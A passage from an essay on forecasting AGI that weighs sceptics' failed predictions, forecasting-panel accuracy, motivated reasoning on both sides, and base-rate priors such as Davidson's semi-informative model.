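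Landgrebe and Smith can reply that their 2019 paper rejected Turing's test as a criterion for AGI, and five minutes of small talk is certainly not dialogue in its full generality. But they also offered a more practical standard, that a machine should be able to discuss an open-ended variety of topics without making people adapt to it. Current models come close to this, though users still have to repeat things that a human colleague would remember. If "full generality" demands more, such as following every conversation that any two people could have, then no human has mastered dialogue either. The strict claim may still be true, but in 2019 it would have been a poor guide to what chatbots would be able to do in 2023.

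### Pinker and Marcus

Alexander accuses Pinker of doubting three times that language models would get much better. In 2019, around the time of GPT-2, Pinker thought further gains in intelligence were implausible. In 2022 he guessed that larger models would keep making GPT-3's elementary mistakes. In 2023 he pointed out that models couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said he doubted that AI would "improve exponentially".

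This is an opponent's account, and the three statements aren't equally strong evidence. The 2022 guess was specific enough to check, and it was wrong. The 2023 example described what a model had just done, so it wasn't a prediction. "Exponentially" means nothing without a chosen measure, though the length of programming task that models can complete has since grown exponentially. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology site relaying a report by The Decoder, Pinker has conceded the main point, that he underestimated how capable language models would become. He also admits that he didn't expect companies to release them so recklessly.

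In 2022, Marcus sided with Pinker. Aaronson recalls in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* that both men, along with two others, were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. In one of his tests, Marcus asked how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another, and GPT-3 got it wrong. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such errors, and GPT-4 answered this question easily. GPT-3's failure showed that one model lacked a skill at the time, but it was poor evidence for the conclusion many readers drew, that the method couldn't acquire the skill.

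Marcus has also been right about a lot. In December 2022, amid wild rumours about GPT-4, he predicted that it would still make things up fluently, would reason unreliably and would not be AGI. In early 2024 he predicted that by the end of the year several companies would have models about as good as GPT-4, that they would fight a price war and that nobody would have a robust solution to hallucination. All of this happened. He also expected no massive advance that year, which is harder to judge because in September OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length, and it proved more important than it first seemed.

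Two of Marcus's predictions are still open. He recalls one of them in his essay. In summer 2025, he listed AI failings that included miscounting letters, breaking the rules of chess, hallucinating and lacking a stable model of the world, and said he found it unbelievable that all of them would be solved in 24 to 36 months. That puts the deadline between summer 2027 and summer 2028. The prediction is fairly safe, since he will be right if even one of the failings remains.

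The other is a bet with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks at the end of 2024. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Judged purely as a gamble, this makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is at least

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%

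Three of the tasks are to produce, with little or no human help, a Pulitzer-worthy book, an Oscar-worthy screenplay and a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery. Marcus wins if AI fails at just those three, which could happen even if AI had improved enormously. The bet is therefore a better test of Brundage's confidence than of whether language models are a dead end.

Other sceptics have done much worse than Marcus. Bregman cites the engineer Dan Luu, who checked 26 predictions by Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, and found that all but one were wrong. In 2025 Zitron thought Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should be fired. A year later Gemini had 750 million. But Zitron's predictions mostly followed from one belief, that the AI boom was about to collapse, so their failure is closer to one large mistake than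 to 25 separate ones. They were also mainly about the AI business, and a sceptic about AGI can still expect AI companies to make money.

### What forecasting panels expected

Panels are a better guide to what informed people expected than individual pundits, who are easy to cherry-pick for their mistakes. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute survey, superforecasters put the chance of an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal score.

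The Brier score measures how bad such a miss is, and lower is better. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 5% chance scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90, and someone who gave it 60% scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. Someone who knows nothing can score 0.25 by always answering 50%. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters scored about 0.95 and the experts 0.84, so both groups would have done far better by answering 50%.

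But one event proves little about a forecaster. Things with a 5% chance do happen, about once in every twenty times. Imagine twenty unrelated events that each really have a 5% chance, one of which occurs. The forecaster who always said 5% has an average score of

(19 × 0.0025 + 0.9025) / 20 ≈ 0.05

The forecaster who always said 60% looked good on the event that happened, but his average score is 0.35. Judging the two forecasters by that event alone would rank the worse one higher.

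People who took the prospect of AGI very seriously also made low forecasts, and were almost as surprised as the sceptics. In early 2022 Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI safety, put the chance of an AI winning olympiad gold by 2025 at about 8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for two decades, gave it at least 16%. Yudkowsky did best of the four, but his score at 16% would still be 0.71.

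A later forecast by the institute was also too low. Its median forecast for one coding benchmark was a score of 14%, and a model scored 33%. How serious the error was depends on how uncertain the forecasters were. If they were nearly sure that the score would fall between 10% and 18%, they badly misjudged the pace of progress, but if they thought anything from 5% to 40% quite likely, 33% was within the range they expected. Two underestimates are stronger evidence than one, but they are not independent, since the same improvements in reasoning probably helped models with both mathematics and code.

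Judging past doubts and promises properly would require hundreds of forecasts with known results, which Sarma and colleagues say the field doesn't have. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly complains that papers constantly call AI progress fast, but few people state exactly how fast it has been or whether anyone predicted it.

The annual State of AI Report is unusual in grading its own predictions. Of the 69 it has graded from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. These rates are hard to interpret because they depend on how bold the predictions were. Still, the record shows that even people who follow the field closely are often wrong about specific events just twelve months ahead.

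### Rutherford and the flying machine

Believers in AGI often cite famous doubts from other fields that proved wrong. In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and a team in Chicago had a reactor running nine years later. In October 1903, *The New York Times* suggested that a flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers flew ten weeks later. Even Wilbur Wright had told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years.

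These stories show that eminent people can be very wrong about technology, including their own, but not how often, because people rarely retell the doubts that turned out to be correct. If experts dismiss a hundred proposed inventions and ten are built anyway, a collection of famous blunders will include only those ten. Its readers could conclude that experts who dismiss an invention are always wrong, even though these experts were right about the other ninety.

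Sceptics can likewise cite failed promises. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a 1955 conference that scientists would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, and there is still no fusion power station. Atomic energy therefore gives each side a stock example, so the outcome of an argument by analogy depends mostly on who chooses the analogy.

Rutherford was right that bombarding atoms with particles, as physicists then did it, took far more energy than it released. Szilard succeeded with a different process. In the terms used for AGI, Rutherford had good evidence for a wrong-method claim but mistakenly treated it as an impossibility claim.

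Timing also creates a less obvious selection bias. A doubt such as "no AGI before 2050" can fail at any time but can't come true until 2050, while a promise such as "AGI by 2040" can come true early but can't fail until 2040. If we count only the long-range claims settled before their deadlines, all the doubts will have failed and all the promises will have succeeded. Successful short-range doubts go unnoticed because nobody thinks they are worth writing down. Someone who predicted at the start of each year since 1956 that AGI wouldn't arrive in the next twelve months would have been right nearly every time, by most definitions of AGI.

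### From narrow doubts to the broad one

The failure of a narrow doubt most weakens a broad doubt that depends on it. Landgrebe and Smith argued in 2019 that AGI is impossible because it requires human dialogue, which no program can produce. That argument fails if programs can now converse well enough for nearly every purpose. AGI could still be impossible, but they would need a different argument to show it, and they offer one about complex systems.

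Often, though, the doubter's mistake was to overestimate how much intelligence the task required. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, another of the sceptics in the 2022 debate, guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue could only play chess, so its victory refuted his guess. But the victory was hardly a step towards AGI, because it showed that chess needs less general intelligence than he had thought. The same may be true of chatting for five minutes or winning an olympiad medal. That explanation becomes less plausible as one system masters more of these tasks, and the important difference between Deep Blue and a modern language model is that the language model can do many of them.

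The failed predictions are also evidence about the doubters' judgement. If someone has repeatedly named things that language models wouldn't do, and the models have done most of them within a few years, her next example deserves little weight on her word alone. But the abilities that models still lack may take much longer, because the easier ones came first. Lasting learning on the job has been on the sceptics' list for years, and so far models have made much less progress on it than they did on olympiad problems or questions about trophies.

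Simon's error is good evidence that clever people close to the work can be wildly optimistic about dates, but weak evidence about the dates forecasters give now, because they have working general-purpose systems to judge from and he had none. The panels' recent errors are more relevant because they concern current methods, and in those cases the panels expected progress to be slower than it was. A sceptic who based her dates on the rate of progress that experts expected in 2022 should now move them earlier. How much earlier is unclear, because the panels underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, where machines can check the answers, and nobody has comparable results for work that only people can judge.

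## Whether doubt, or belief, is motivated reasoning

Each side in the dispute over AGI tends to attribute the other's failed predictions to wishful thinking. Believers say that doubters can't bear the thought of a machine cleverer than they are, or hate AI companies too much to notice what their products can do. Doubters say that believers have money in AI, or hope that a superintelligence will save them from death. These are psychological claims about particular people, and they need their own evidence.

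### How a wish affects reasoning

Motivated reasoning is seeking or judging evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants. The standard account is the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). It distinguishes people who want the right answer, whatever it is (an *accuracy goal*), from people who want a particular answer (a *directional goal*). Experimenters can create an accuracy goal by telling people they will have to justify their judgements to others. This makes people rely less on first impressions, but only if they are told before they see the evidence.

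People who want to reach a particular conclusion can't believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and if they can't, they often accept a conclusion they don't want. But their wish affects which memories and rules of reasoning come to mind while they build the case. A student who wants to think she will do well at university may remember her good exam results more easily than her bad ones. All the results she remembers are real, so her reasoning seems fair to her, and she doesn't notice that she would have remembered different results if she had wanted a different conclusion.

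People can therefore think carefully and still be biased. In one experiment, people read a detailed study reporting either that caffeine made a serious disease worse or that it helped. Heavy coffee drinkers were harder to persuade that caffeine was harmful, and people who drank little coffee were harder to persuade that it was beneficial. Those who disliked the result listed fewer strengths in the study's methods. They could still tell the stronger parts from the weaker ones, but they rated all of them lower than other readers did.

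A convenient conclusion is not enough to show bias. A homeowner who expects house prices to rise may have studied the figures carefully. Kunda recommends giving the same evidence to people with opposite wishes, or giving people with the same wish evidence pointing in opposite directions, to see whether their standards change. In a well-known 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read one study finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Each group found more fault with the methods of the study it disagreed with.

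Holding evidence to unequal standards can be reasonable. If a kitchen scale shows that an apple weighs four kilograms, the cook should suspect the scale, but she needn't check it when it shows 150 grams. Likewise, someone with good reason to think capital punishment deters crime may be right to look harder at a study that finds otherwise. To separate the effect of wishes from that of earlier beliefs, Kunda gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among men, who had presumably heard the same things about caffeine, consumption made no difference. The gap among the women also disappeared when the article described the health risks as minor.

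The same test applies to arguments about AGI. A sceptic who attributes high benchmark scores to contamination should look just as hard for faults in the benchmark when scores are low. On SWE-bench Verified, many of the faults lowered scores. A believer who blames the harness for a model's failure at unfamiliar games should ask whether a harness that gives the model more help explains its later success.

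### Doubt as a comfort

Turing thought the "heads in the sand" objection was too weak to need refuting, and suggested consoling its supporters instead. He suspected that the feeling behind it was strongest in intellectual people, because they value thinking more than other people do and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it.

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist, has revived the idea. Mind Matters (2026) reports that he thinks society is in denial, the first stage of grief, because people fear losing their "cognitive supremacy" to machines. Mind Matters replies that denial is a human reaction, whereas "denialism" means rejecting established facts. It also complains that he attributes sceptical slogans to pundits without naming any of them. The reply is a good one, because the early arrival of AGI is a forecast, not an established fact, and people can reject a forecast for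 good reasons. Mind Matters belongs to the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, so it may have its own reasons for wanting the human mind to be special, but that doesn't weaken its reply.

According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, Richard Susskind, who writes about technology and the professions, often hears people criticise ChatGPT and then finds that they have never used it. He also describes a self-serving bias that he calls "Not Us Thinking", in which professionals expect AI to transform other people's work but not their own. If lawyers say that machines can replace accountants but not lawyers, and accountants say the reverse, they can't both be right. Fear for their jobs could cause this mistake, but people could also make it because they know the difficult parts of their own work and know less about everyone else's.

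### Doubt as a strategy

When research in the 1950s linked cigarettes to lung cancer, tobacco companies only had to persuade the public that the science was unsettled, not prove that smoking was safe, since governments are slow to regulate on uncertain evidence. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in 1969. Other industries later used the same strategy against the evidence on acid rain and global warming.

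Doubt of this kind is *politicised scepticism*. Unlike *intellectual scepticism*, it serves a purpose other than understanding the subject better. The same statement can serve both purposes, and a company can use doubts that a scholar sincerely holds.

People suspected some superintelligence sceptics of political motives well before ChatGPT. AI researchers who remembered the funding cuts of the 1970s and 1980s had a reason to play down grand predictions, because another round of disappointment could have damaged their field. Pinker's doubts fit the story of human progress in his books, but nobody has documented that this is why he holds them. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, also expressed doubts about superintelligence, and their companies had an interest in avoiding regulation.

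In 2018, superintelligence scepticism didn't look much like the tobacco campaign. Sceptics weren't paying for advertisements and mostly weren't attacking the scholars they disagreed with. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) also compares scepticism about AI risk with other scepticism about science. The comparison is useful as a warning about tactics, but it makes it easy to assume what is in dispute. Doctors could count lung cancer deaths, but nobody has yet observed a superintelligence.

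### Politics on the left and right

In 2026 several writers accused the American left of letting its dislike of AI companies distort its view of what AI can do. In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) quotes *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1* describing language models as machines that merely predict or rearrange words. He traces the idea to a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and others, which called such models "stochastic parrots". He also compares it to the old argument against global warming that carbon dioxide, at only 0.04% of the atmosphere, is too scarce to matter, which ignores how the gas absorbs infrared radiation. Saying that a model only predicts the next word similarly describes a mechanism without showing how much it can do.

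This answers the argument well, but it doesn't show why anyone accepts it. Four magazines might repeat a mistake because they dislike AI companies, or because their writers all read the same linguist. The journalist Jesse Singal does make a claim about motive in *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*, where he says that Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna let moral outrage about AI colour their judgement of its usefulness. His example is Bender's advice that another journalist should ask a librarian, not an AI system, for a first account of why Rome fell. Singal had mocked the advice by making light of what librarians do. He apologised for that and said he had made the same kind of mistake.

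Among his critics, Osita Nwanevu replied that whether a model can really think matters in practice, because it affects whether the model can be a doctor or only a doctor's tool. Freddie deBoer asked whether it was denialism to point out that company heads' short-term predictions keep failing, that models still hallucinate, and that the promised productivity gains don't appear in the data. Some of these points are stronger than others, but calling them denialism doesn't answer any of them. Diehl, in *The AI Backlash is to be Expected*, adds that the industry has earned much of the distrust. Distrust of a company is a good reason to discount its claims about its own products, but a much weaker reason to discount a test that outsiders designed and marked.

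Cause and effect may also be the reverse of what Singal suggests. Someone who has concluded that chatbots don't work will naturally be angry with companies that sell them to hospitals and schools. Her anger and her low opinion of AI would then go together even though the anger hadn't distorted her judgment.

Sceptics also differ in their politics. *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024) sorts them into about nine groups, including cognitive scientists, teachers, artists and programmers who enjoy finding odd errors. Only one group, which it calls neo-Luddite, comes close to thinking that AI is both fake and bad. Many of the cognitive scientists are curious about AI and think AGI is achievable, though not just by making language models larger, so hatred of Silicon Valley can't explain their views.

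*The Nation* is still hostile to AI companies, but it no longer dismisses their products. In September 2026 it published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which described a summer of hacking by AI agents and called for aggressive regulation. Futrelle is as hostile to the companies as the magazine's earlier writers, but he takes the systems' abilities seriously. One article can't show what the left in general thinks, but this one shows that dislike of the industry is compatible with a high estimate of AI's abilities as well as a low one.

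On the right, the best-known doubts are about whether AI is dangerous, not how capable it will become. The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'*, a reprint from the liberal monitoring group Media Matters, collects examples from September 2026. President Trump called the push for a slowdown a "hoax" and said its supporters had made the same kind of prediction about climate change. The broadcasters Sean Hannity and Ben Shapiro made the same comparison. People can hold these views without thinking that AGI is far off, and someone who wants America to win a race to superintelligence probably thinks it is close.

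Both camps use climate change as an analogy. Kagan-Kans compares people who dismiss AI to those who deny global warming, while Trump compares people who fear AI to those who warn about global warming. The comparison seems to depend more on what each already thinks of climate science and AI than on any similarity between the two subjects.

### Money and salvation

The commercial motive that once seemed to explain why company heads doubted AGI is now used to explain why they believe in it. Schmidt, one of the doubters of the 2010s, later wrote a book with Henry Kissinger and Craig Mundie that treats AGI as a decisive force in world politics. A company has reasons to tell investors that its technology will soon be immensely powerful, and to tell regulators that it is harmless. If the same motive could explain either statement, the fact that a company made one of them is not good evidence that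 the motive produced it.

Critics can still point to large incentives. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, describes AGI as central to the sales pitch of companies that need huge investments in computing power. It cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI in their agreement as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. In its view, the promise of AGI also gives governments an excuse to neglect AI's current harms. It argues that warnings of human extinction help the industry too, because they make flawed systems look all-powerful.

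In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, adds military contractors and officials, who can justify expensive weapons by warning that China might win the race to superintelligence. He also cites a McKinsey forecast that spending on data centres will exceed $5 trillion by 2030. Lindsay calls much of the resulting talk "motivated bullshit", using the word as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, for talk by someone who, unlike a liar, doesn't care what the truth is.

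A financial stake, like anger on the other side, may be the result of a belief. A woman who buys shares in a chip company because she expects AGI soon then has a reason to keep expecting it, but the shares didn't cause her original belief. Researchers who think AGI is near are also more likely to apply to companies trying to build it. A survey that found stronger belief among shareholders and employees would therefore not show that money had changed anyone's mind. To show that, it would have to follow the same people before and after they acquired the stake.

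Lindsay also draws a stronger conclusion than the incentives support, putting the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. If people would say that AGI was near whether or not it was, their saying so isn't evidence for or against it. He argues separately that computers don't care about anything and so can't make the commitments that human judgement requires, though he accepts that a short essay can't do justice to the questions this raises. Chess programs play well without caring about winning, so he would need to show which intellectual tasks do require caring, and why.

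In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus attacks the executives' motives, saying that making outlandish claims is practically part of a modern chief executive's job. His other points don't depend on those motives. He observes that the executives haven't defined the singularity, that some employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI are quietly rehiring, and that by his count current AI can do at most two of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage.

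Lindsay also compares talk of AGI to a religious prophecy in which a godlike machine arrives, the faithful upload their minds and live for ever, and everyone else suffers the robot apocalypse. Some people do hope that superintelligence will cure ageing, so they have a reason to want it before they die, and this could bias their forecasts. According to the *Maes-Garreau law*, people tend to predict that a technology they welcome will arrive at the latest date that still falls within their own lifetime.

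If everyone expected to live to 80 and predicted that AI would arrive the year they turned 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 60-year-old 20, so the correlation between age and predicted wait would be −1. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 in a collection of past predictions, which is practically zero. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, had assembled a database of 95 such predictions. In a related analysis, described in *AI timeline predictions*, Sotala compared 37 predictions with the year in which each forecaster could expect to die. Only 6 (16%) fell within five years of that date. If the predictions had been scattered evenly over 60 years, about 17% would have done so by chance.

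A comment on *AI timeline predictions* suggests there may be a weaker pattern, in which most of the forecasters expected AI within their lifetimes. But a 40-year-old with excellent reasons to expect AI in 25 years would also fit this pattern. These predictions are older than modern language models, and people who forecast now could be different. Still, the idea that forecasters base their dates for AI on when they expect to die failed a fair test.

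### Warnings that cost something

Some people have given up money or position to warn about AI, which counts against the accusation that people believe in AGI because they profit from it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take the shares away. Futrelle reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Two more researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, then left for METR.

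These decisions are good evidence that the people who made them meant what they said, but weaker evidence that they were right. In 1844 some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return that October. They were sincere, but their neighbours could learn nothing about the date from their sacrifice. Unlike the Millerites, the former employees had worked with unreleased systems, so their opinions carry some information because of what they saw. What they gave up to speak only makes it more likely that they are reporting it honestly.

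Someone who gives up money to leave a company and warn the world may still have other motives, such as attention, admiration and a sense of purpose. Warnings from people who stay are harder to interpret. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said he personally puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. His employer benefits if people think its models are powerful, but few companies would choose to advertise themselves that way. In September 2026 Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called for a slowdown, and The National Memo reports that Altman put off OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until 2027. The delay looks expensive, though Lindsay had already argued in 2025 that safety rules would protect leading firms from new competitors.

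Fear is an odd motive for believing in superintelligence, because frightened people usually want to hear that they are safe. In Kunda's caffeine experiment, the women with the most to fear were the ones who doubted the article. Her account therefore suggests that dreading superintelligence should make people sceptical about it, as Turing thought. A person might still enjoy being alarmed, particularly if her friends respect her for it, but then her motive is belonging or status.

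### Experiments on judgements of AI

To show that wishes distort judgements of AI's ability, researchers would have to separate wishes from earlier beliefs, as the caffeine experiment did. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that partly does this. The researchers asked 129 students at a Chinese university to rate, from 1 to 5, the logic of two short texts on the same topic, one written by Baidu's chatbot and the other by a student. They didn't tell the students which was which, but about nine in ten later identified the chatbot's text.

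The 49 students who had no preparation gave the chatbot's text an average of 3.56 and the human text 4.20. The other 80, who first heard a half-hour lecture on logical argument, gave them 3.46 and 3.78. The lecture seems to have made students stricter mainly with the human writer, whose text was lively but poorly argued. Students who preferred one text tended to list only its strengths and only the other's weaknesses. Those who preferred the chatbot's text often praised its evidence, some of which the chatbot had invented.

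In a second study, 233 student volunteers rated the texts and gave their views on AI writing. Cun and colleagues report that the students' general opinion of AI's logic best predicted which text they preferred (p = 0.001), and conclude that preconceptions influenced the ratings. That may be right, but the questionnaire seems to have asked for opinions about AI after the ratings, so reading a badly argued text could have lowered a student's opinion of AI. One table, as labelled, also shows the opposite pattern, with a lower opinion of AI's logic among students who preferred the chatbot's text. The labels are probably in the wrong order, but the discrepancy makes the result hard to rely on. The main limitation is that the study measured what students believed about AI, not what they wanted to be true.

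Research on creative work is similarly inconclusive about motive. *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* suggests that people may rate AI art lower to defend the belief that human beings are special. That is an interpretation, and a preference for handmade things could also produce the bias. *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression* reports two small experiments, with 43 and 83 people, in which participants were fairly open to AI in areas once thought exclusively human.

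A better experiment could copy the caffeine study. Researchers could give professional translators a report on machine translation. Half would read that it now equals the best human work, and half that it still falls well short. Translators with thirty years of work ahead of them have much more to lose than those about to retire, but both groups know the subject well. If only the younger translators found extra faults in the first version, their interests would be the most likely cause. The same design would work for believers, comparing employees who own shares in an AI company with employees in similar jobs who don't.

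### What a biased witness can tell us

Even a proven motive has a limited effect on the question of when AGI will arrive. To take invented figures, imagine an expert with no stake in the answer. If AGI is far away, there is an 80% chance that she will express doubt about its early arrival. If it is near, the chance is 20%. Her doubt then has a likelihood ratio of

0.80 / 0.20 = 4

in favour of AGI being far away. Someone who began at 50% should move to 80% after hearing her.

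A committed critic would express doubt almost regardless of the evidence, with a probability of 95% if AGI is far and 90% if it is near. His doubt has a likelihood ratio of

0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06

and should move the listener from 50% to only about 51%. It would take 26 such critics, all judging independently, to provide as much evidence as the one neutral expert. The same figures apply to a chief executive who would announce that AGI was near in almost any circumstances.

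A biased critic's doubts are almost no evidence about whether AGI is near. They would be evidence that it is near only if he expressed doubt more often when AGI was near than when it was far off. People mistakenly treat bias as evidence for the opposite view when they become more confident in AGI because they find its critics tiresome, or less confident because they find its promoters greedy.

A statement that goes against the speaker's interests can be much stronger evidence. With the figures above, the critic would fail to express doubt 5% of the time if AGI is far off and 10% of the time if it is near, so his silence would favour its being near by a ratio of 2. If he instead failed to express doubt only 1% of the time when AGI is far off, and still 10% when it is near, the ratio would be 0.10/0.01 = 10. Pinker's admission that he underestimated language models therefore deserves attention,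 as does the acknowledgement by Marcus and his co-authors that models have solved open problems in mathematics.

It is hard to know whom to treat as a committed critic. A believer could assign the figures 0.95 and 0.90 to everyone who disagrees with her and never have to learn from any of them. That would be the kind of double standard that reveals motivated reasoning. She needs evidence about each person, such as whether he has ever changed his view when the facts changed.

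### Why an argument survives its author's motives

We have to trust a speaker to accept their testimony, but not to accept an argument whose premises we can check. If a tobacco company's statistician points out an error in a calculation, anyone can check by repeating it. Dismissing the point because of who pays him would be the *genetic fallacy*, judging a claim by its origin instead of the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing by a fire and imagining a snake with its tail in its mouth. That image would be a very poor reason to believe in the structure, but chemists have other evidence for it.

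Wanting a particular conclusion can even lead someone to a better argument. In an experiment Kunda describes, people estimated how likely it was that a certain car was green. They knew what proportion of cars were green but usually ignored it, a serious statistical error. When the experimenters asked them to answer as the lawyer for the green car company, they used the proportion and gave much lower estimates if green cars were rare. They may have been looking for anything that would help their client, but the proportion was relevant regardless of their motive.

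Alexander keeps the two questions apart in his open letter to Pinker. He first answers Pinker's four arguments, then explains at length why he thinks Pinker's public writing about AI has been dishonourable. A reader can accept either the answers or the personal attack and reject the other.

Motives matter more when an argument depends on facts that outsiders can't check. Anyone can follow Thorstad's reasoning about research getting harder, whatever he may hope for. But when Anthropic removes the analysis of possible bottlenecks from METR's report on its research, readers have to take part of the conclusion on trust, and the company's interests become relevant. True facts can also mislead if they are selected, as when a prosecutor leaves out those that help the defendant. A motive is therefore a good reason to ask whether the speaker has left out evidence, although it doesn't show that they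 have.

### When exposing a motive does undermine a belief

Some arguments from motive avoid the genetic fallacy. Someone making a *debunking argument* claims that whatever caused a belief would have caused it whether or not it was true, so the believer has no right to be confident, though the belief may still be true. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo. A man who learns that his belief came from such a pill has no reason to think Napoleon won, but he hasn't learned that Napoleon lost, so he should look it up.

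A debunking argument about AGI would have the same form. If a woman doubts that AGI is near only because she hates Silicon Valley, and would doubt it whatever the models could do, her doubt lacks doxastic justification. It could still have propositional justification, because the evidence for it might be strong. She should look at the evidence again, and she may well reach the same conclusion.

Showing that a motive caused someone's belief is harder than showing that the motive exists. Nearly everyone in this dispute has some motive, and many people have several that conflict. An AI researcher may want AGI to arrive soon because she owns shares in an AI company, but also want it delayed because she worries about her children. If having a motive were enough to discredit a belief, hardly anyone could hold a justified opinion about AGI, including the people who accuse others of bias. Someone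 who attributes a belief to motivated reasoning has to show that the person would have held it even if the evidence had been different.

The best clue to whether someone's reasoning is motivated is how they respond when the evidence changes. Hinton said in 2023 that he had once thought machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer did. He changed his mind after seeing what language models could do, and against the interests of his employer, so it would be hard to argue that his belief had nothing to do with the evidence. Motivated reasoning would be easier to show in a forecaster who has postponed his date for AGI every year without changing his reasons, or in a sceptic who picks a new task each time machines master the last one and never becomes less confident.

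## Base rates, burden of proof and stakes

Even an impartial forecaster needs an initial credence before she weighs the evidence. Forecasters often start from a *base rate*, the frequency of an event in similar past cases. For example, a car insurer that hasn't seen a nineteen-year-old drive starts with the accident rate for drivers her age. AGI has no such rate because, by most definitions, nobody has built it, so forecasters have to construct one from cases that resemble it only loosely.

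### A starting credence from seventy years of research

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year she learns only how much effort is going into the research and that nobody has yet built AGI. Davidson asks how likely she should think it is that AGI will be built by a later date. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

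The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen on each of the past N days. His rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2). The rule works badly for AI. Before any real research, the record contains only the two imaginary trials, so the rule gives a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance of building it within ten years. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast.

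Davidson keeps the method but starts with a less hopeful record, of one imaginary success in f trials. Each year without AGI adds a failure, so after T years the chance of success in the next year is 1/(f + T), and the chance of another failure is (f + T − 1)/(f + T). To find the chance of n more failures in a row, multiply n such fractions together. Nearly everything cancels, leaving (f + T − 1)/(f + T + n − 1). The chance of AGI within n more years is therefore

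n / (f + T + n − 1)

In 2026, T is 70. The table gives the results for several values of f.

| f | Chance of AGI in the first ten years of research | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 without success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Davidson prefers a value of about 300 for f, which gives an even chance of success within the first 299 years. He considers anything from 100 to 1,000 reasonable.

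Sceptics often point out that researchers have failed to build AGI for seventy years. As the table shows, this should barely change the forecast of anyone who expected the work to be hard. With f at 300, seventy years of failure lower the chance for the next year from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. For someone who expected quick success, with f at 2, they lower it from 1 in 2 to 1 in 72. The long failure is a good reason not to be very confident that AGI is close, but it can't justify a credence near zero. A forecaster who starts near zero must have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take many centuries.

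A reader commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Epoch AI's explanation of the method, calls the approach useless, arguing that AI research has no clear "first trial" and that the chance of success in 1956 has little to do with the chance today. It is odd to treat each year as an independent trial with the same chance of success, when nobody could have built AGI on the computers of 1957. Davidson replies that this assumption need not be taken literally. He also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. It gave a much lower chance in the early years, but after about fifty years the two models agreed to within a factor of two, as long as he made no assumption about how many steps remained. That is accurate enough for a starting point, but not for choosing between 2% and 4%.

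### Which past cases to count

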